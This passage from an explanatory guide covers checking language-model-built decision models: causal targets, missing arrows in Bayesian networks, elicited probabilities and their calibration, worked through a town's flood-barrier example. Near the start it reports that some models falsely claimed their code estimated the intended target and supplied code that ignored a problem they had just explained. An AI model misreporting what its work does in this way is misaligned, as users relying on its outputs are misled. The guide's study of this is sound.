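| an instruction to train only on cases without intervention | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| formal target, assumption and procedure together | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 |

The 78% for employment probably overstates the newer models' ability. Researchers in causal inference have studied those data for decades, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the language models were trained on this literature. Results also varied a lot between the newer models. Without guidance, Claude Opus 5.5 got child welfare right in 24 of 30 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.1 in 7.

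The jump in the table's second row is encouraging, but the prompt contained strong hints. It included the information that screening may have protective effects and that the decision column could be used in training but not in the final program. Someone who writes that has already noticed the problem, though noticing it doesn't require statistics. A hotline worker, or a town employee who remembers the sandbags, could supply the sentence about protective effects.

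The code needs to be read as well as the explanation. With no guidance, 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses explained the problem and then supplied code that did not address it. The figure was 40% in healthcare and 14% in employment. Of the 86 such responses in child welfare, 63 warned that the code did not estimate the risk without intervention. These responses are defensible, because the prompt literally asked for a prediction of the recorded column. But the code still produces a score for every child, and whoever uses the scores later may never see the warning.

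The August models also sometimes made false claims. Under the three prompts that described the setting in plain language, 8.1% of their responses were misleading, nearly always because the models said the code estimated the intended target when it did not. For the September models, this happened in 2 of 1,350 responses.

Even the near-perfect scores at the bottom of the table mean only that the code follows a procedure that is suitable if ignorability and overlap hold. When the prompt simply told the language models to train on cases without intervention, they nearly always did, but only 2% of the August models' correct responses and 21% of the September models' named even one of the assumptions. Whether the assumptions hold depends on how hotline staff made their decisions, which cannot be determined from the code.

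Correcting for decision dependency can leave other faults in a target. Zhang and Coston give the example of a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted spending as a stand-in for medical need. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Estimating what spending would have been without the care programme would not have fixed this.

Expert analysts tend to adopt whichever outcome measure their AI agent favours, so the town can protect itself by writing down each target before it reads the draft. For the 20m, the target might be "the damage, at today's prices, from a flood above five metres at the town bridge, with no barrier and no sandbags". Someone then has to trace the source of the language model's figure and check whether it matches the target.

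### Choices that nobody stated

A short program can contain several decisions that its user never made. Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, counted such decisions in 180 programs that language models had written from vague prompts. Wu counts a choice as an implicit assumption if the prompt does not state it, the code behaves as though it were true, and a different choice would also satisfy the prompt but change the program's behavior. One prompt asked for code to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The seven-line answer returned the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers themselves, stopped at the first match, and returned an empty list if there was no match, although the prompt specified none of these behaviors.

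Wu counted 676 such choices, or 3.8 per program, in programs that averaged about 11 lines. Every program had at least two. GPT-4o drafted the list, and two developers checked 111 of its entries and kept 109. They checked only entries already on the list, so the programs may contain choices that GPT-4o missed.

The definition also applies to the town's calculation, even though that is only two lines long. The calculation leaves out the barrier's upkeep and any harm that the diverted water does downstream, and it allows for at most one severe flood in ten years. Each of these choices has an alternative that would fit the town's request equally well.

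Asking the language model to list its own assumptions makes sense, but the list will have gaps. Under a strict test, where a description had to name the same decision as the reference list, the best combination of open-source models reached an F1 score of 0.66. GPT-4o scored 0.81, but against a reference list it had drafted itself. The wording of the request also matters. In a preliminary trial on 30 tasks, with looser matching, asking for the choices made in the code scored 0.59, while asking for clarifying questions scored 0.37. Wu has the language model reason about each choice and name a realistic alternative before filling in a structured record.

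In *How Far Are We?*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had language models write full reports on 97 problems from China's postgraduate contest in mathematical modelling, and scored each stage of the work out of ten. The language models came close to expert level at understanding the problem. They typically scored 4 to 6 for making assumptions, building the mathematical model and solving it, and 2 to 3 for code and validation.

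The most common fault in how the reports handled assumptions was failing to check them. The next was failing to give the conditions under which they hold, followed by failing to discuss their effect on the result. Unrealistic assumptions were the least common of the five faults listed. The assumptions usually sounded sensible, but the reports gave a reviewer no way to find out whether they were true.

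These language models date from 2024 and 2025 (versions of Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, plus o4-mini), so their low marks for code are poor evidence about current models. The tendency to leave out conditions seems to have persisted, since the September 2026 models rarely named an assumption in Zhang and Coston's test.

Liu and colleagues also compared two ways of marking the reports. A generic rubric, with headings such as problem analysis and modelling rigour, gave most reports between 6.5 and 8.5. Its agreement with expert judges was 0.012, which is close to none, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Criteria written separately for each part of each problem reached 0.673. The judges, three contest medallists, had scored the reports against those same criteria, which probably raised that figure. The measure also penalises a rubric for being too generous across the board, even if it ranks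 the reports correctly.

A reviewer should avoid questions that any fluent report can satisfy, such as "Are the assumptions clearly stated?" A question like "Does the 0.8 come from floods above five metres?" is much harder to satisfy with good prose alone.

### Missing variables and missing arrows

Language models are also well suited to finding omitted variables. In *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?*, Shaposhnyk, Zahorska and Yanushkevich (2025) used GPT-4o and Claude to build a Bayesian network of sleep, stress and work from a data set of 400 rows. One model proposed the causal links, and the other reviewed them and named several influences missing from the data, including depression, flexible working hours and income. These are possible confounders, meaning common causes that make two things move together even if neither affects the other. Income, for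 instance, could affect both a person's stress and their working conditions.

The definitions of the variables need checking as well. In *Scalability of Bayesian Network Structure Elicitation with Large Language Models*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2024) asked language models to interpret the abbreviated variable names in a published network about growing barley. Five different variables received the same definition, the nitrogen content of the soil. In another network, Llama 2 attached most of the arrows to "Urinary tract infection", a variable that was not on the list it was given.

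Missing arrows are harder to notice, and one of them could decide the town's case. If the diagram has no arrow from the height of the flood to whether the barrier holds, the barrier gets the same 0.8 chance of holding at any height. Suppose the 0.8 is the manufacturer's average over all floods that reached its barriers. Three-quarters of those floods were moderate, and the barriers held in 90% of them. The rest were severe, and the barriers held in only half:

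0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8

The average is correct, but the town's calculation only counts damage from severe floods, so it needs the 0.5. The expected cost of buying becomes:

2m + 0.15 × 0.5 × 20m = 3.5m

Doing nothing still costs 3.0m, so the advice reverses. Checking the 0.8 against the manufacturer's records would not have caught the error, because the figure matches the records.

A reviewer can look for such gaps by going through the variables one at a time with someone who knows the subject. For each variable, the reviewer asks, "Once you know the values of its parents, would learning anything else, apart from the things it influences, change your probability for it?" If so, an arrow or a variable is missing. Whether the barrier holds has no parents in this diagram, so the engineer only has to say whether knowing the height of the river would change the probability of 0.8.

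This works for eight variables but becomes laborious for large networks. Hailfinder, a published weather-forecasting network, has 56 variables and 66 arrows, which leaves 1,474 pairs of variables with no arrow between them.

The direction of an arrow matters whenever someone plans to act on the result. For comparison, Shaposhnyk and colleagues built a second network with a purely statistical method, and it had arrows from stress to occupation and from occupation to age. Such a network can still predict well, because stress, occupation and age are associated in the data. But anyone who used it to plan a stress-reduction programme would conclude that the programme changes people's jobs and ages.

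### How well language models draw the arrows

Tests on published networks suggest that language models often leave arrows out. Babakov and colleagues had a language model invent several experts with different backgrounds, collected a graph from each one and kept the arrows that a majority proposed. With GPT-4, this method recovered a five-variable network exactly. On a liver-disease network with 123 arrows, it missed about 118 and added 5 wrong ones. Across all ten networks, it missed about 400 of 458 arrows and added about 42, counting a reversed arrow as both a miss and an addition. That is about 442 errors, only slightly fewer than the 458 that ten graphs with no arrows would have.

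Adding invented experts has limited benefit, because they all rely on the same language model. Three or more produced better graphs than one, but for networks with more than 60 arrows the graphs were still only about as good as random guesses. The invented experts also disagreed about which arrows to draw.

GPT-4 dates from 2023. PromptBN, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models*, tested with OpenAI's later o3 model, asks for the whole graph in one go. The language model has to give the graph twice, once as a list of parents for each variable and once as a list of arrows. Software checks that the two versions match and that no arrows run in a circle, and asks again if they fail. The table shows the average number of corrections (arrows to add, remove or turn round) needed to reach the published network:

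| Network | Full descriptions of the variables | Variable names only |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cancer | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Child | 21.6 | 27.3 |
| Insurance | 35.6 | 41.3 |
| Alarm | 41.8 | 43.8 |
| Hailfinder | 76.8 | 118.7 |

Insurance has 52 arrows, Alarm 46 and Hailfinder 66. PromptBN therefore did clearly better than a blank graph on Insurance, slightly better on Alarm and worse on Hailfinder.

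The perfect score on Asia may not show that a language model can structure a new problem. Asia and the other networks in the table are standard test cases whose diagrams have been public for years, so the model may have seen the answers in training. Babakov and colleagues tested for this by giving GPT-4 only the reference to the paper that introduced a network and its web address, and asking it to list the variables. GPT-4 named 86% of the variables in Alarm and 52% of those in Insurance, using the exact labels from the public files, so they dropped both networks from their comparison.

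Zhang and colleagues argue that PromptBN reasons and doesn't just remember, because it does worse when given only the variable names. The drop on Hailfinder gives this some support. But with the names alone, PromptBN still recovered Asia exactly, and its Alarm network needed only two extra corrections. A language model that partly remembers a network could also do worse with fewer cues, so the test cannot distinguish memory from reasoning.

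Newer and less famous networks are a fairer guide to how PromptBN would do on the town's problem. On a network about blockchain, PromptBN's graph needed 15.2 corrections, while one from an ordinary statistical algorithm with only 100 rows of data needed 13.0. The figures were 45.0 and 29.0 on a network about Covid, and 15.6 and 33.0 on one called disputed3. A town with even modest records should use them to test the arrows. A stronger language model doesn't guarantee a better graph. On Alarm, o3-pro's graph needed 44.8 corrections and the older GPT-4o's needed 32.0.

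All these scores measure agreement with a published network, which is itself somebody's judgement. When no such network exists, researchers need another yardstick, and some of the available ones are misleading. Shaposhnyk and colleagues used entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(X) = −Σ P(xᵢ) log P(xᵢ)

The variables' average entropy was 1.4237 for the language models' network, 1.4770 for the statistical one and 1.4773 for one that human experts drew. The researchers take the lower figure as a sign of higher confidence and precision. Lower entropy does indicate confidence, but not whether that confidence is justified. The entropy of the town's flood variable is 0.61 bits with p = 0.15, and would fall to 0.08 bits if someone changed p to 0.01 for no reason. The decision model would then look far more certain, even though the actual flood risk hadn't changed.

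Another problem with the comparison is that the averages cover different variables. The statistical network includes age but the language models' network does not, so part of the gap may come from the choice of variables.

Agreement between language models is also weak evidence. The reviewing model confirmed 10 of the 12 links the first model proposed, but it was shown the first model's answers, and the two were probably trained on much of the same text. Both accepted a link from physical activity to quality of sleep that was not statistically significant in the data (p = 0.60). The data set is small, so the link may still be real, and a reviewer should mark it as untested.

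### The assumption list

The results of these checks belong in a list kept with the decision model. Each entry needs a claim, its source, a test and the effect on the recommendation if the claim is false. The language model can draft the list, but people who know the river, the barrier and the town's finances should correct it and add what is missing. If a claim has no source, writing "No source" is more useful than having the language model add a citation afterwards.

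For the town, the list might begin like this. The amounts in the last column are illustrative, and each row changes one thing at a time:

| Claim | Source | Test | Effect if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only options are this barrier and doing nothing | The language model's reading of the request | Ask an engineer and an insurer for alternatives with prices | A 1m embankment that holds half the time costs 2.5m and beats the barrier |
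| The barrier holds as often in severe floods as in moderate ones | No source; the arrow is missing | Ask the manufacturer for failures by water height | At 0.5 in severe floods, buying costs 3.5m and the advice reverses |
| The barrier needs no upkeep | No source; the calculation has no term for it | Get a quote for ten years of maintenance | At 50,000 a year, buying costs 3.1m and the advice reverses |
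| The diverted water harms nobody | No source; the town never said whose losses count | Ask a hydrologist about properties downstream | With 0.5m of expected damage there, buying costs 3.1m and the advice reverses, if the town counts its neighbours' losses |
| 20m is the damage with no defences | The language model's estimate | Find out whether crews used sandbags in past floods | At 25m, doing nothing costs 3.75m and buying costs 2.75m, so the case for buying gets stronger |

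The last column shows which questions to settle first. The sandbag question can wait, because the likely error would only strengthen the advice to buy. The town should settle the other four questions before debating whether p is 0.15 or 0.12.

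## Checking the probabilities the language model supplied

Once the town has settled its options, its arrows and the exact meaning of p, a reviewer still has to decide how much weight to give the language model's answer of 0.15.

### Ways of asking for a probability

The simplest method is to ask about one state at a time. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) describe the relevant variables in a prompt and then ask, for example, how probable lung cancer is in someone who smokes. They tell the language model to give its reasoning and then its best guess as a number from 0 to 1, and warn it that the guess will involve a lot of estimation. Software repeats the question for every state of the variable and every combination of its parents' states.

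Answers to separate questions may not add up to one, so the software divides each raw answer r by the total:

qᵢ = rᵢ / (r₁ + … + rₘ)

If the language model gives 0.15 for a severe flood and, in a separate query, 0.75 for no severe flood, the answers add up to 0.9 and are rescaled to 0.167 and 0.833 in the table. The finished table doesn't show that the raw answers failed to add up to 1, so a reviewer should ask for them. A total of 0.9 is a small discrepancy, but a total of 1.6 would mean that at least one answer was badly wrong.

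The language model can also give a whole distribution in one reply, such as (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). This takes one query per row, however many states the variable has. But the model writes the numbers in order, so the first can influence the rest.

A quantity like the 20m of flood damage needs a range as well as a best guess. In one prompt, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OPENESTIMATE*, asked for five quantiles, from a value that the truth has only a 5% chance of falling below to one it has only a 5% chance of exceeding. In another, they asked for the type of distribution and its parameters, which invites mistakes with units. The lognormal distribution, a common choice for prices, takes its parameters as logarithms, so a median of $30 needs a parameter of about 3.4. They warned in the prompt that entering 30 would put the median at 10 trillion dollars. They dropped one small language model,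 Llama 3.1 8B, from their main analysis because it kept getting units wrong. Converting each distribution back into ordinary units, such as dollars or years, is a quick way to catch these errors.

The last method is a panel of personas, such as the 100 invented customers that Rahul and Chowdhury used for their Ayurvedic network. Each query includes a persona, a description of the network, the possible states and what each state means. Software discards replies that are not numbers or whose probabilities add up to something far from one, then averages the rest.

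### Eighty published networks

Nafar and colleagues tested the first two methods on 80 networks from a public collection that Leonelli (2024), in *bnRep*, describes. They gave each language model the published structure and asked only for the probabilities. To measure the error in one row of a table, they used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

p is the published probability and q is the language model's. The result is in bits and is zero when p and q match. The result for a whole network was the sum of the results for its rows, each weighted by how often that row's combination of parents' states occurs.

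The main comparison was with a uniform table, which gives every state the same probability. Asking about one state at a time gave better probabilities than the uniform table for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, although the evidence was weak for DeepSeek-V3. It also did better than asking for the whole distribution for seven of the eight language models. When every row counted equally, whole-distribution answers were worse than the uniform table for most language models. o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, did worse than their ordinary counterparts.

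Another comparison built the tables from the probability the language model assigns internally to the next word, such as "true", instead of from a number it writes out. These tables were worse than random ones, so reviewers should be wary of a tool that gets its probabilities this way.

The uniform table is easy to beat for rare events. Suppose the true probability of a severe flood is 0.05. A uniform guess of 0.5 scores 0.71 bits, and the language model's 0.15 scores 0.07, where lower is better. The language model's score is about ten times better, but its probability is still three times too high, and that error would lead the town to buy a barrier it shouldn't.

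The weighting also makes errors in rare circumstances count for little. In the town's network, the row for a severe flood with the barrier in place counts only in proportion to how often severe floods happen, even though a 20m loss for the town depends on that row.

Overconfidence has the opposite effect on the score, because KL divergence penalizes it heavily. If the true probability were 0.15, an answer of 0.01 would score 0.40 bits, slightly worse than the uniform guess at 0.39. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of the language models on networks whose probabilities lie near 0 or 1 and the worst on networks with more even probabilities, which Nafar and colleagues take as a sign of overconfidence. Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the reverse pattern, and GPT-4o was in between. These models date from 2024, so a reviewer cannot assume that a newer Claude or Gemini behaves the same way.

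The results also varied by subject. Most language models beat the uniform table in medicine, even without descriptions of the variables, but most did poorly in environmental science, the field closest to the town's problem. The average result over 80 networks is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of a flood probability.

### Where the published probabilities came from

All these scores use the published tables as the correct answers. Leonelli's collection labels each network by where its probabilities came from, which can be data, established knowledge, experts, a mixture or values made up for testing. Nafar and colleagues break their results down by subject, number of parents and number of states, but not by this label. They do not report how many of the 80 tables are expert guesses.

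The meaning of a score depends on the source of the table used for comparison. If the table came from data, a close match is evidence of accuracy. If the table is artificial, it has no right answer. If it came from experts, a close match shows only that the language model gives answers similar to theirs, and people's 95% ranges can miss the truth a third of the time. A poor match with an expert's table is also ambiguous, since the language model may sometimes have been closer to reality than the expert was.

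As with the published structures, the language models may have seen these tables in training, which would inflate the scores. Nafar and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. To check that the language models respond to the content of the question, they replaced the variable names with unrelated ones, and accuracy fell to just above that of random numbers. But accuracy would also fall if a language model had memorised the tables.

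Real outcomes provide a better test. Nafar and colleagues used GPT-4o to fill in the probability tables of networks that classify cases in nine data sets, for example by predicting which Titanic passengers survived. They used two network structures, one that a search algorithm learned from the data and one, called naive Bayes, in which the outcome is the only parent of every other variable. The table below gives the average macro F1, which is the F1 score averaged over the possible outcomes.

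| Source of the probabilities | Learned structure | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Language model alone | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Ten rows of data alone | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Language model and ten rows | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All the training data | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Ten rows of data gave better results than the language model, and combining the two did about as well as using the full training data. However, someone with only ten rows could not expect to reach 0.70, because the search algorithm learned its structure from all the training data, and Nafar and colleagues used the rows they had set aside to choose how heavily to weight the language model's answers.

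Some tables were also much worse than the averages suggest. On HouseVotes84, a data set of votes in the US Congress, GPT-4o's probabilities scored 0.24 on the learned structure, far below the 0.52 for random guessing, so its tables tended to point to the wrong party. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.93 on the same structure when asked for whole distributions. A reviewer who saw only one set of tables would have had no reason to suspect that another language model would give nearly opposite answers.

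### Estimating statistics that nobody has published

Renda and colleagues reduced the risk of contamination by making up new questions. They took public data on salaries, company finance and health, and picked random combinations of up to three conditions. One question was the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level within a certain range. They could compute the answer from the data, but it is unlikely to appear in any text. This gave them 178 statistics, including some simple ones without conditions.

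They asked each language model for a prior on the statistic and compared its mean with an estimate from a few randomly drawn records. The table shows how often the prior from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, was closer to the truth:

| Records in the rival estimate | Salaries | Company finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 51% | 74% |
| 10 | 22% | 51% | 60% |
| 20 | 13% | 49% | 47% |
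| 30 | 9% | 51% | 38% |

Renda and colleagues conclude that the priors were worth about five records overall, but this varied a lot by subject. For salaries, estimates from five records were usually better than the language model's. For company finance, even 30 records only matched the language model, probably because a few enormous deals can distort the average of a small sample.

With 30 records, starting from the language model's prior gave a better estimate than starting from a nearly flat one 82% of the time for company finance and 71% for salaries, but only half the time for health. As in the classification test, the language model's numbers were more useful when added to data than when used in place of it.

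All the language models also tended to overestimate. The true value fell in the bottom quarter of their distributions more than a quarter of the time. This alone does not justify lowering the town's 0.15, because the statistics were mostly averages such as salaries and cholesterol levels. But errors that tend in the same direction do not cancel out over many estimates. If a decision model adds up twenty costs from the same language model, the total could be too high by a proportion similar to that of the individual costs.

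The language models' stated uncertainty was not much help in finding the bad estimates. On the health questions, the models tended to be more accurate when they gave narrower distributions, but not reliably so on salaries or company finance. Some distributions were also too narrow. With a well-calibrated normal distribution, 80% of true values lie within about 1.3 standard deviations of the mean, but for company finance, even the best language models needed three standard deviations to cover 80%. On salaries, they were underconfident.

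Renda and colleagues then tried to improve the priors of o4-mini and GPT-4o by changing the temperature (which controls how random the output is) or the reasoning effort, the system prompt and the way they asked. None of the changes made an important difference. Nafar and colleagues likewise found that describing the network's purpose or leaving out the reasoning did not affect their overall results. Individual answers can still move in both directions while the average stays the same, so rewording the question could shift the town's 0.15. But these results show that changing the prompt does not reliably produce better numbers.

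Two related projects obtain priors from language models in a similar way. In the first, as Renda and colleagues describe it, Selby and colleagues compared language models' priors with those of human experts in psychology studies and with weather records. They found that such priors can sometimes help later analysis, according to Nafar and colleagues. The second, AutoElicit, obtains priors for the coefficients of linear regressions.

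### Newer language models

The language models in those tests date from 2023 to 2025. In *ProbabilityBench* (October 2026), Dai, Tang and colleagues tested more recent models on simulated problems whose exact probabilities they could compute. In one problem, on credit risk, a formula with a hidden random element determines which companies default. The language model reads a short memo about a company and estimates its probability of default. For one healthcare business in a contracting economy, the correct probability is 0.123.

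Researchers compared eight language models with eight specialised systems built to output probabilities, giving each one 25 solved examples. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest to the true probabilities on credit risk, and GPT-5.6 Terra came closest on whether a paper passes peer review. The best language models compete with specialised systems on accuracy, but the specialised systems often gave better value for money.

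More examples did not always help. GPT-5.6 Luna's average divergence on peer review, calculated with natural logarithms, rose from 0.199 with no examples to 0.411 with 50. Stating 55% when the true probability is 24% gives a divergence of 0.199, and stating 68% gives 0.407. On credit risk, the same language model improved with examples. Results also differed considerably between sets of examples. A town that pastes its river records into the prompt therefore cannot count on getting a better probability. This section later describes a more dependable way to use those records.

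Dai and colleagues' problems test whether a language model can weigh the evidence it is given. The rules of the simulated worlds are invented, so the problems don't test whether the model knows how often a particular river floods. A strong result on credit risk therefore supports the town's flood probability only indirectly.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, compared language models' probabilities with real frequencies, though the models dated from 2024 and 2025. They asked 11 models to guess the age at which an American of a given sex and minimum age would die, and to give the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supplied the actual probabilities. The models' average confidence that a guess was within one year was 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. For within 20 years,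 their average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. Their confidence changed with the difficulty of the question, but much too little.

Reasoning models had a much lower average calibration error here (0.037) than the other models (0.150). Nafar and colleagues found the opposite with o3 and DeepSeek-R1, so choosing a reasoning model is not a safe general rule.

Michael and colleagues also found that most answers were round numbers. Non-reasoning models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases and reasoning models in 61.1%. The town's 0.15 is a multiple of 5%, and lowering it to the next multiple, 0.10, would reverse the recommendation. The language model may not have distinguished between 0.12 and 0.15, even though the decision depends on the difference.

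### Numbers that contradict each other

A reviewer can find some errors without any data, because probabilities have to obey rules. One useful check is to ask for the same quantity in another form. In a new conversation, the town could ask for the probability a of a severe flood in a single year. If years are independent, the ten-year probability should be

1 − (1 − a)¹⁰

An answer of 1.6% a year agrees with 0.15. An answer of 1% gives 0.096, and at that probability buying the barrier costs 2.38m and doing nothing costs 1.91m. The check cannot determine which answer is right, but it would show the town that the recommendation depends on the wording of the question.

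Another check is whether the probability changes when the prompt mentions money. It shouldn't, because the chance of a flood, for example, does not depend on the price of a barrier. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested this with six small language models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. For each of 200 cases, such as a student who might drop out, the researchers asked the models for a probability based on the evidence alone. Then they asked again in a new conversation that included the costs of acting and of not acting.

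When the language models answered directly, their probabilities shifted by 0.16 to 0.24, after allowing for ordinary variation between runs. A shift that large could double the town's 0.15 or reduce it to zero. Between a quarter and a half of the decisions also contradicted the probability the language model had just stated. Step-by-step reasoning reduced this to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models. Yamin and colleagues note that earlier evaluations found the leading language models imperfect but fairly coherent, so these figures mainly concern organisations that run a small model on their own computers.

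The town loses nothing by taking this precaution with any language model. It should ask for the probability p in a conversation that does not mention the barrier, and leave the decision to ordinary software. For a similar reason, interviewers at the Stanford Research Institute asked whether the expert had a stake in the outcome.

Passing such checks is still weak evidence of accuracy. Kandris, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-assisted elicitation of conditional probabilities in causal networks*, worked on a problem close to the town's, a network for judging how green spaces and rainwater control affect runoff and temperature in cities. They cut down the number of questions with a formula called noisy-OR, which assumes that each cause can produce the effect independently:

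P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × Π (1 − pᵢ)

The product is taken over the causes that are present. Each pᵢ is the probability that one cause produces the effect by itself, and the leak is the probability that something unlisted produces it. Suppose high water alone makes a barrier fail with probability 0.10, a jammed gate alone does so with probability 0.08, and anything else does so with probability 0.03. When the water is high and the gate is jammed, the formula gives a failure probability of 1 − 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.92, or about 0.20. For ten possible causes, the formula needs 11 numbers instead of the 1,024 in a full table.

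The language models' numbers passed the coherence checks, varied little between repeated runs and ranked scenarios in a plausible order of risk. But they differed from the experts' numbers on individual parameters, and when Kandris and colleagues tested the network on climate scenarios, some of the errors carried through to its results. The researchers recommend using the language models' numbers as a starting point, under expert supervision.

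### Numbers that come with a citation

A probability from a document is easier to check than one from a language model's memory. Kandris and colleagues also gave open-source language models a selected set of documents to retrieve from and cite. With the documents, these models did about as well as commercial language models without them, and their answers were easier to trace. This is useful even where the numbers stay the same, because a hydrologist can open the cited document and see which river it describes.

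Health economists have tested chatbots on a similar task, finding the inputs for cost-effectiveness calculations. In *Exploring LLMs in the Conceptual and Functional Construction of Health Economic Models*, Veljanoska and Szende (2025) compared ChatGPT-4's inputs with those of a published analysis of tests for Alzheimer's disease. ChatGPT-4's accuracy figures for the tests differed from the published ones by 1 to 9%, and its utilities differed by a factor of less than 1.1. But its figure for the incidence of mild cognitive impairment was roughly half the published one, and some of its costs were up to twice those in the published analysis.

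This pattern makes sense because a test's accuracy is a property of the test, and studies report it in a standard form, whereas costs and incidence depend on the country, the year and who counts as a case. The 20m damage figure in the town's decision model is one of these costs. If the true figure were 10m, buying would cost 2.3m and doing nothing would cost only 1.5m.

*Benchmarking Generative AI Tools for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis (CEA) Model Input Curation* (Ganna, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on finding five inputs for an existing analysis of treatments for depression. Two reviewers scored the results out of 12, giving ChatGPT and Claude 10 and Gemini 9. Each tool finished within ten minutes. The tools lost points mainly for leaving out information about uncertainty and for giving citations that were hard to trace, and less for wrong values.

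Five inputs are too few to establish an error rate, and depression is heavily studied, so the results may not carry over to less studied diseases. The test does suggest that reviewers should spend their time checking cited numbers against their sources. For each one, they should open the source, find the number, copy the range the source reports and check that the number measures the right quantity. A citation to a study of the wrong subject, such as a different river, is worse than no citation if it stops people from questioning the number.

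### Why a hundred answers can be worth little more than one

Asking the language model the same question repeatedly mostly measures how stable its answer is, not how accurate. If the town gets 0.15 twenty times in a row, the number could still be wrong, because every run uses the same training and a misconception about the river would appear in all twenty. Nafar and colleagues tried up to five repeated answers per question and found that this made no meaningful difference to their overall results, probably because their temperature setting left little randomness to average out.

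Personas produce more variety, but their errors still have a common source. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If N estimates are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, their average is as good as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With 100 personas and a correlation of 0.8, this comes to 1.25. A thousand personas would also come to 1.25, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ. The 0.8 is only an illustration. Nobody has measured the correlation for Rahul and Chowdhury's panel, which would require knowing the true probabilities.

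They write that a larger panel would make the estimates more precise but would not correct errors that the personas share. Their trimming rule doesn't correct shared errors either. It removes the personas who disagree most with the others, and those may be the closest to the truth if the whole panel is biased. They also suggest surveying language models from several providers. This should help to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

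Their other argument for the tables is that the network reproduced seven of eleven predictions from theories in health psychology, which they say could not have happened if the tables were random or systematically biased. This result is good evidence against random tables. But a language model that had absorbed textbook accounts of those theories would reproduce their predictions whether or not real patients behave that way. The network's structure also came from those theories, so the check adds very little outside information.

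Disagreement among the model's answers is more informative than agreement. If the answers for p range from 0.05 to 0.30 depending on the persona or the wording, the town knows not to rely on any of them.

### Using records to correct the guess

If the town can find even a few records, it can combine them with the language model's number by a simple formula. Nafar and colleagues treat the language model's probability as a batch of imaginary observations, known as pseudocounts:

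p = (αq + c) / (α + n)

Here q is the language model's probability, n is the number of real observations, and c is the number of those in which the event occurred. The weight α is the number of observations q counts for. The probabilistic program for the town's archives used the same calculation, with a Beta(3, 17) prior that had a weight of 20.

Suppose that instead of those archives, the town finds 40 ten-year records from comparable places, and only one of them includes a severe flood. With q = 0.15 and α = 10:

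p = (10 × 0.15 + 1) / (10 + 40) = 2.5 / 50 = 0.05

The expected costs become:

- without the barrier: 0.05 × 20m = 1.0m
- with the barrier: 2m + 0.05 × 0.2 × 20m = 2.2m

The barrier is no longer worth buying.

There is no standard value for the weight α, so someone has to choose it. In their main tests, Nafar and colleagues set it to 1/n, so with three data points the language model's estimate counted as a third of a data point. For classification they usually set it to half the number of data points. Renda and colleagues' figure of about five records is a reasonable guide, although they were mostly estimating averages, and it suggests that a weight of 10 is high. The choice hardly matters here, because the guess would have to count for more than 160 ten-year records, or 1,600 years of observation, before the barrier became worth buying again.

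The choice of "comparable" places deserves more scrutiny than α. A hydrologist should confirm that the 40 places flood about as readily as the town does, since records from towns on higher ground would make p too low. The records also need to be reasonably independent, for the same reason the personas do. If they all come from one valley in the same decade, a single dry spell could explain why 39 of them show no flood.

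In a row with no data, both c and n are zero and the formula returns q unchanged. Nafar and colleagues found that the language model's numbers still improved a typical network with 1,000 data points, because unusual combinations rarely turn up in the data. With 10,000 data points, the data alone did best. As data accumulates, the guesses therefore keep their influence longest in the rows for rare combinations, such as a record flood and a jammed gate, so a reviewer should check those rows first.

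### What to record with each number

Before language models supplied any probabilities, *A Comprehensive Scoping Review of Bayesian Networks in Healthcare* (2020) recommended that anyone who takes parameters from the literature should list the publications, explain how they selected the values and state how far they trust them. Leonelli's collection shows why one label for a whole network is not enough. If a network combines data with expert judgment, the label does not tell a user which probabilities came from data and which from experts.

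The town's record for p could look like this:

- *Quantity:* the probability that the river rises above five metres at the town bridge at least once in the next ten years.
- *First value:* 0.15, from a language model. The raw answers were 0.15 and 0.85, so rescaling changed nothing.
- *Grounds:* none. The language model cited no document.
- *How the town asked:* the provider, the exact version, the date, the settings and the full prompt, which did not mention the barrier or its price.
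- *Cross-check:* the answer to the one-year question and the ten-year probability it implies.
- *Data:* one severe flood in 40 ten-year records, with the location and dates of each, and the name of the hydrologist who judged them comparable.
- *Current value:* 0.05, with the guess weighted as ten records, and the name of the person who chose that weight.

The barrier's price needs a much shorter entry, because a written quote can replace the language model's guess. The entry for the 0.8 probability that the barrier holds may need to be longer. It should give the number of severe floods in the manufacturer's records, how many of them the barriers held back, and whether anyone other than the manufacturer did the counting.

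## Checking the code and the computation

A language model can draw sensible arrows and start from well-sourced numbers but still write code that computes the wrong thing. A probabilistic program that estimates p from river records is harder to check than the town's two lines of arithmetic, because it can return a plausible but wrong number without an error message.

### How a program can run and still be wrong

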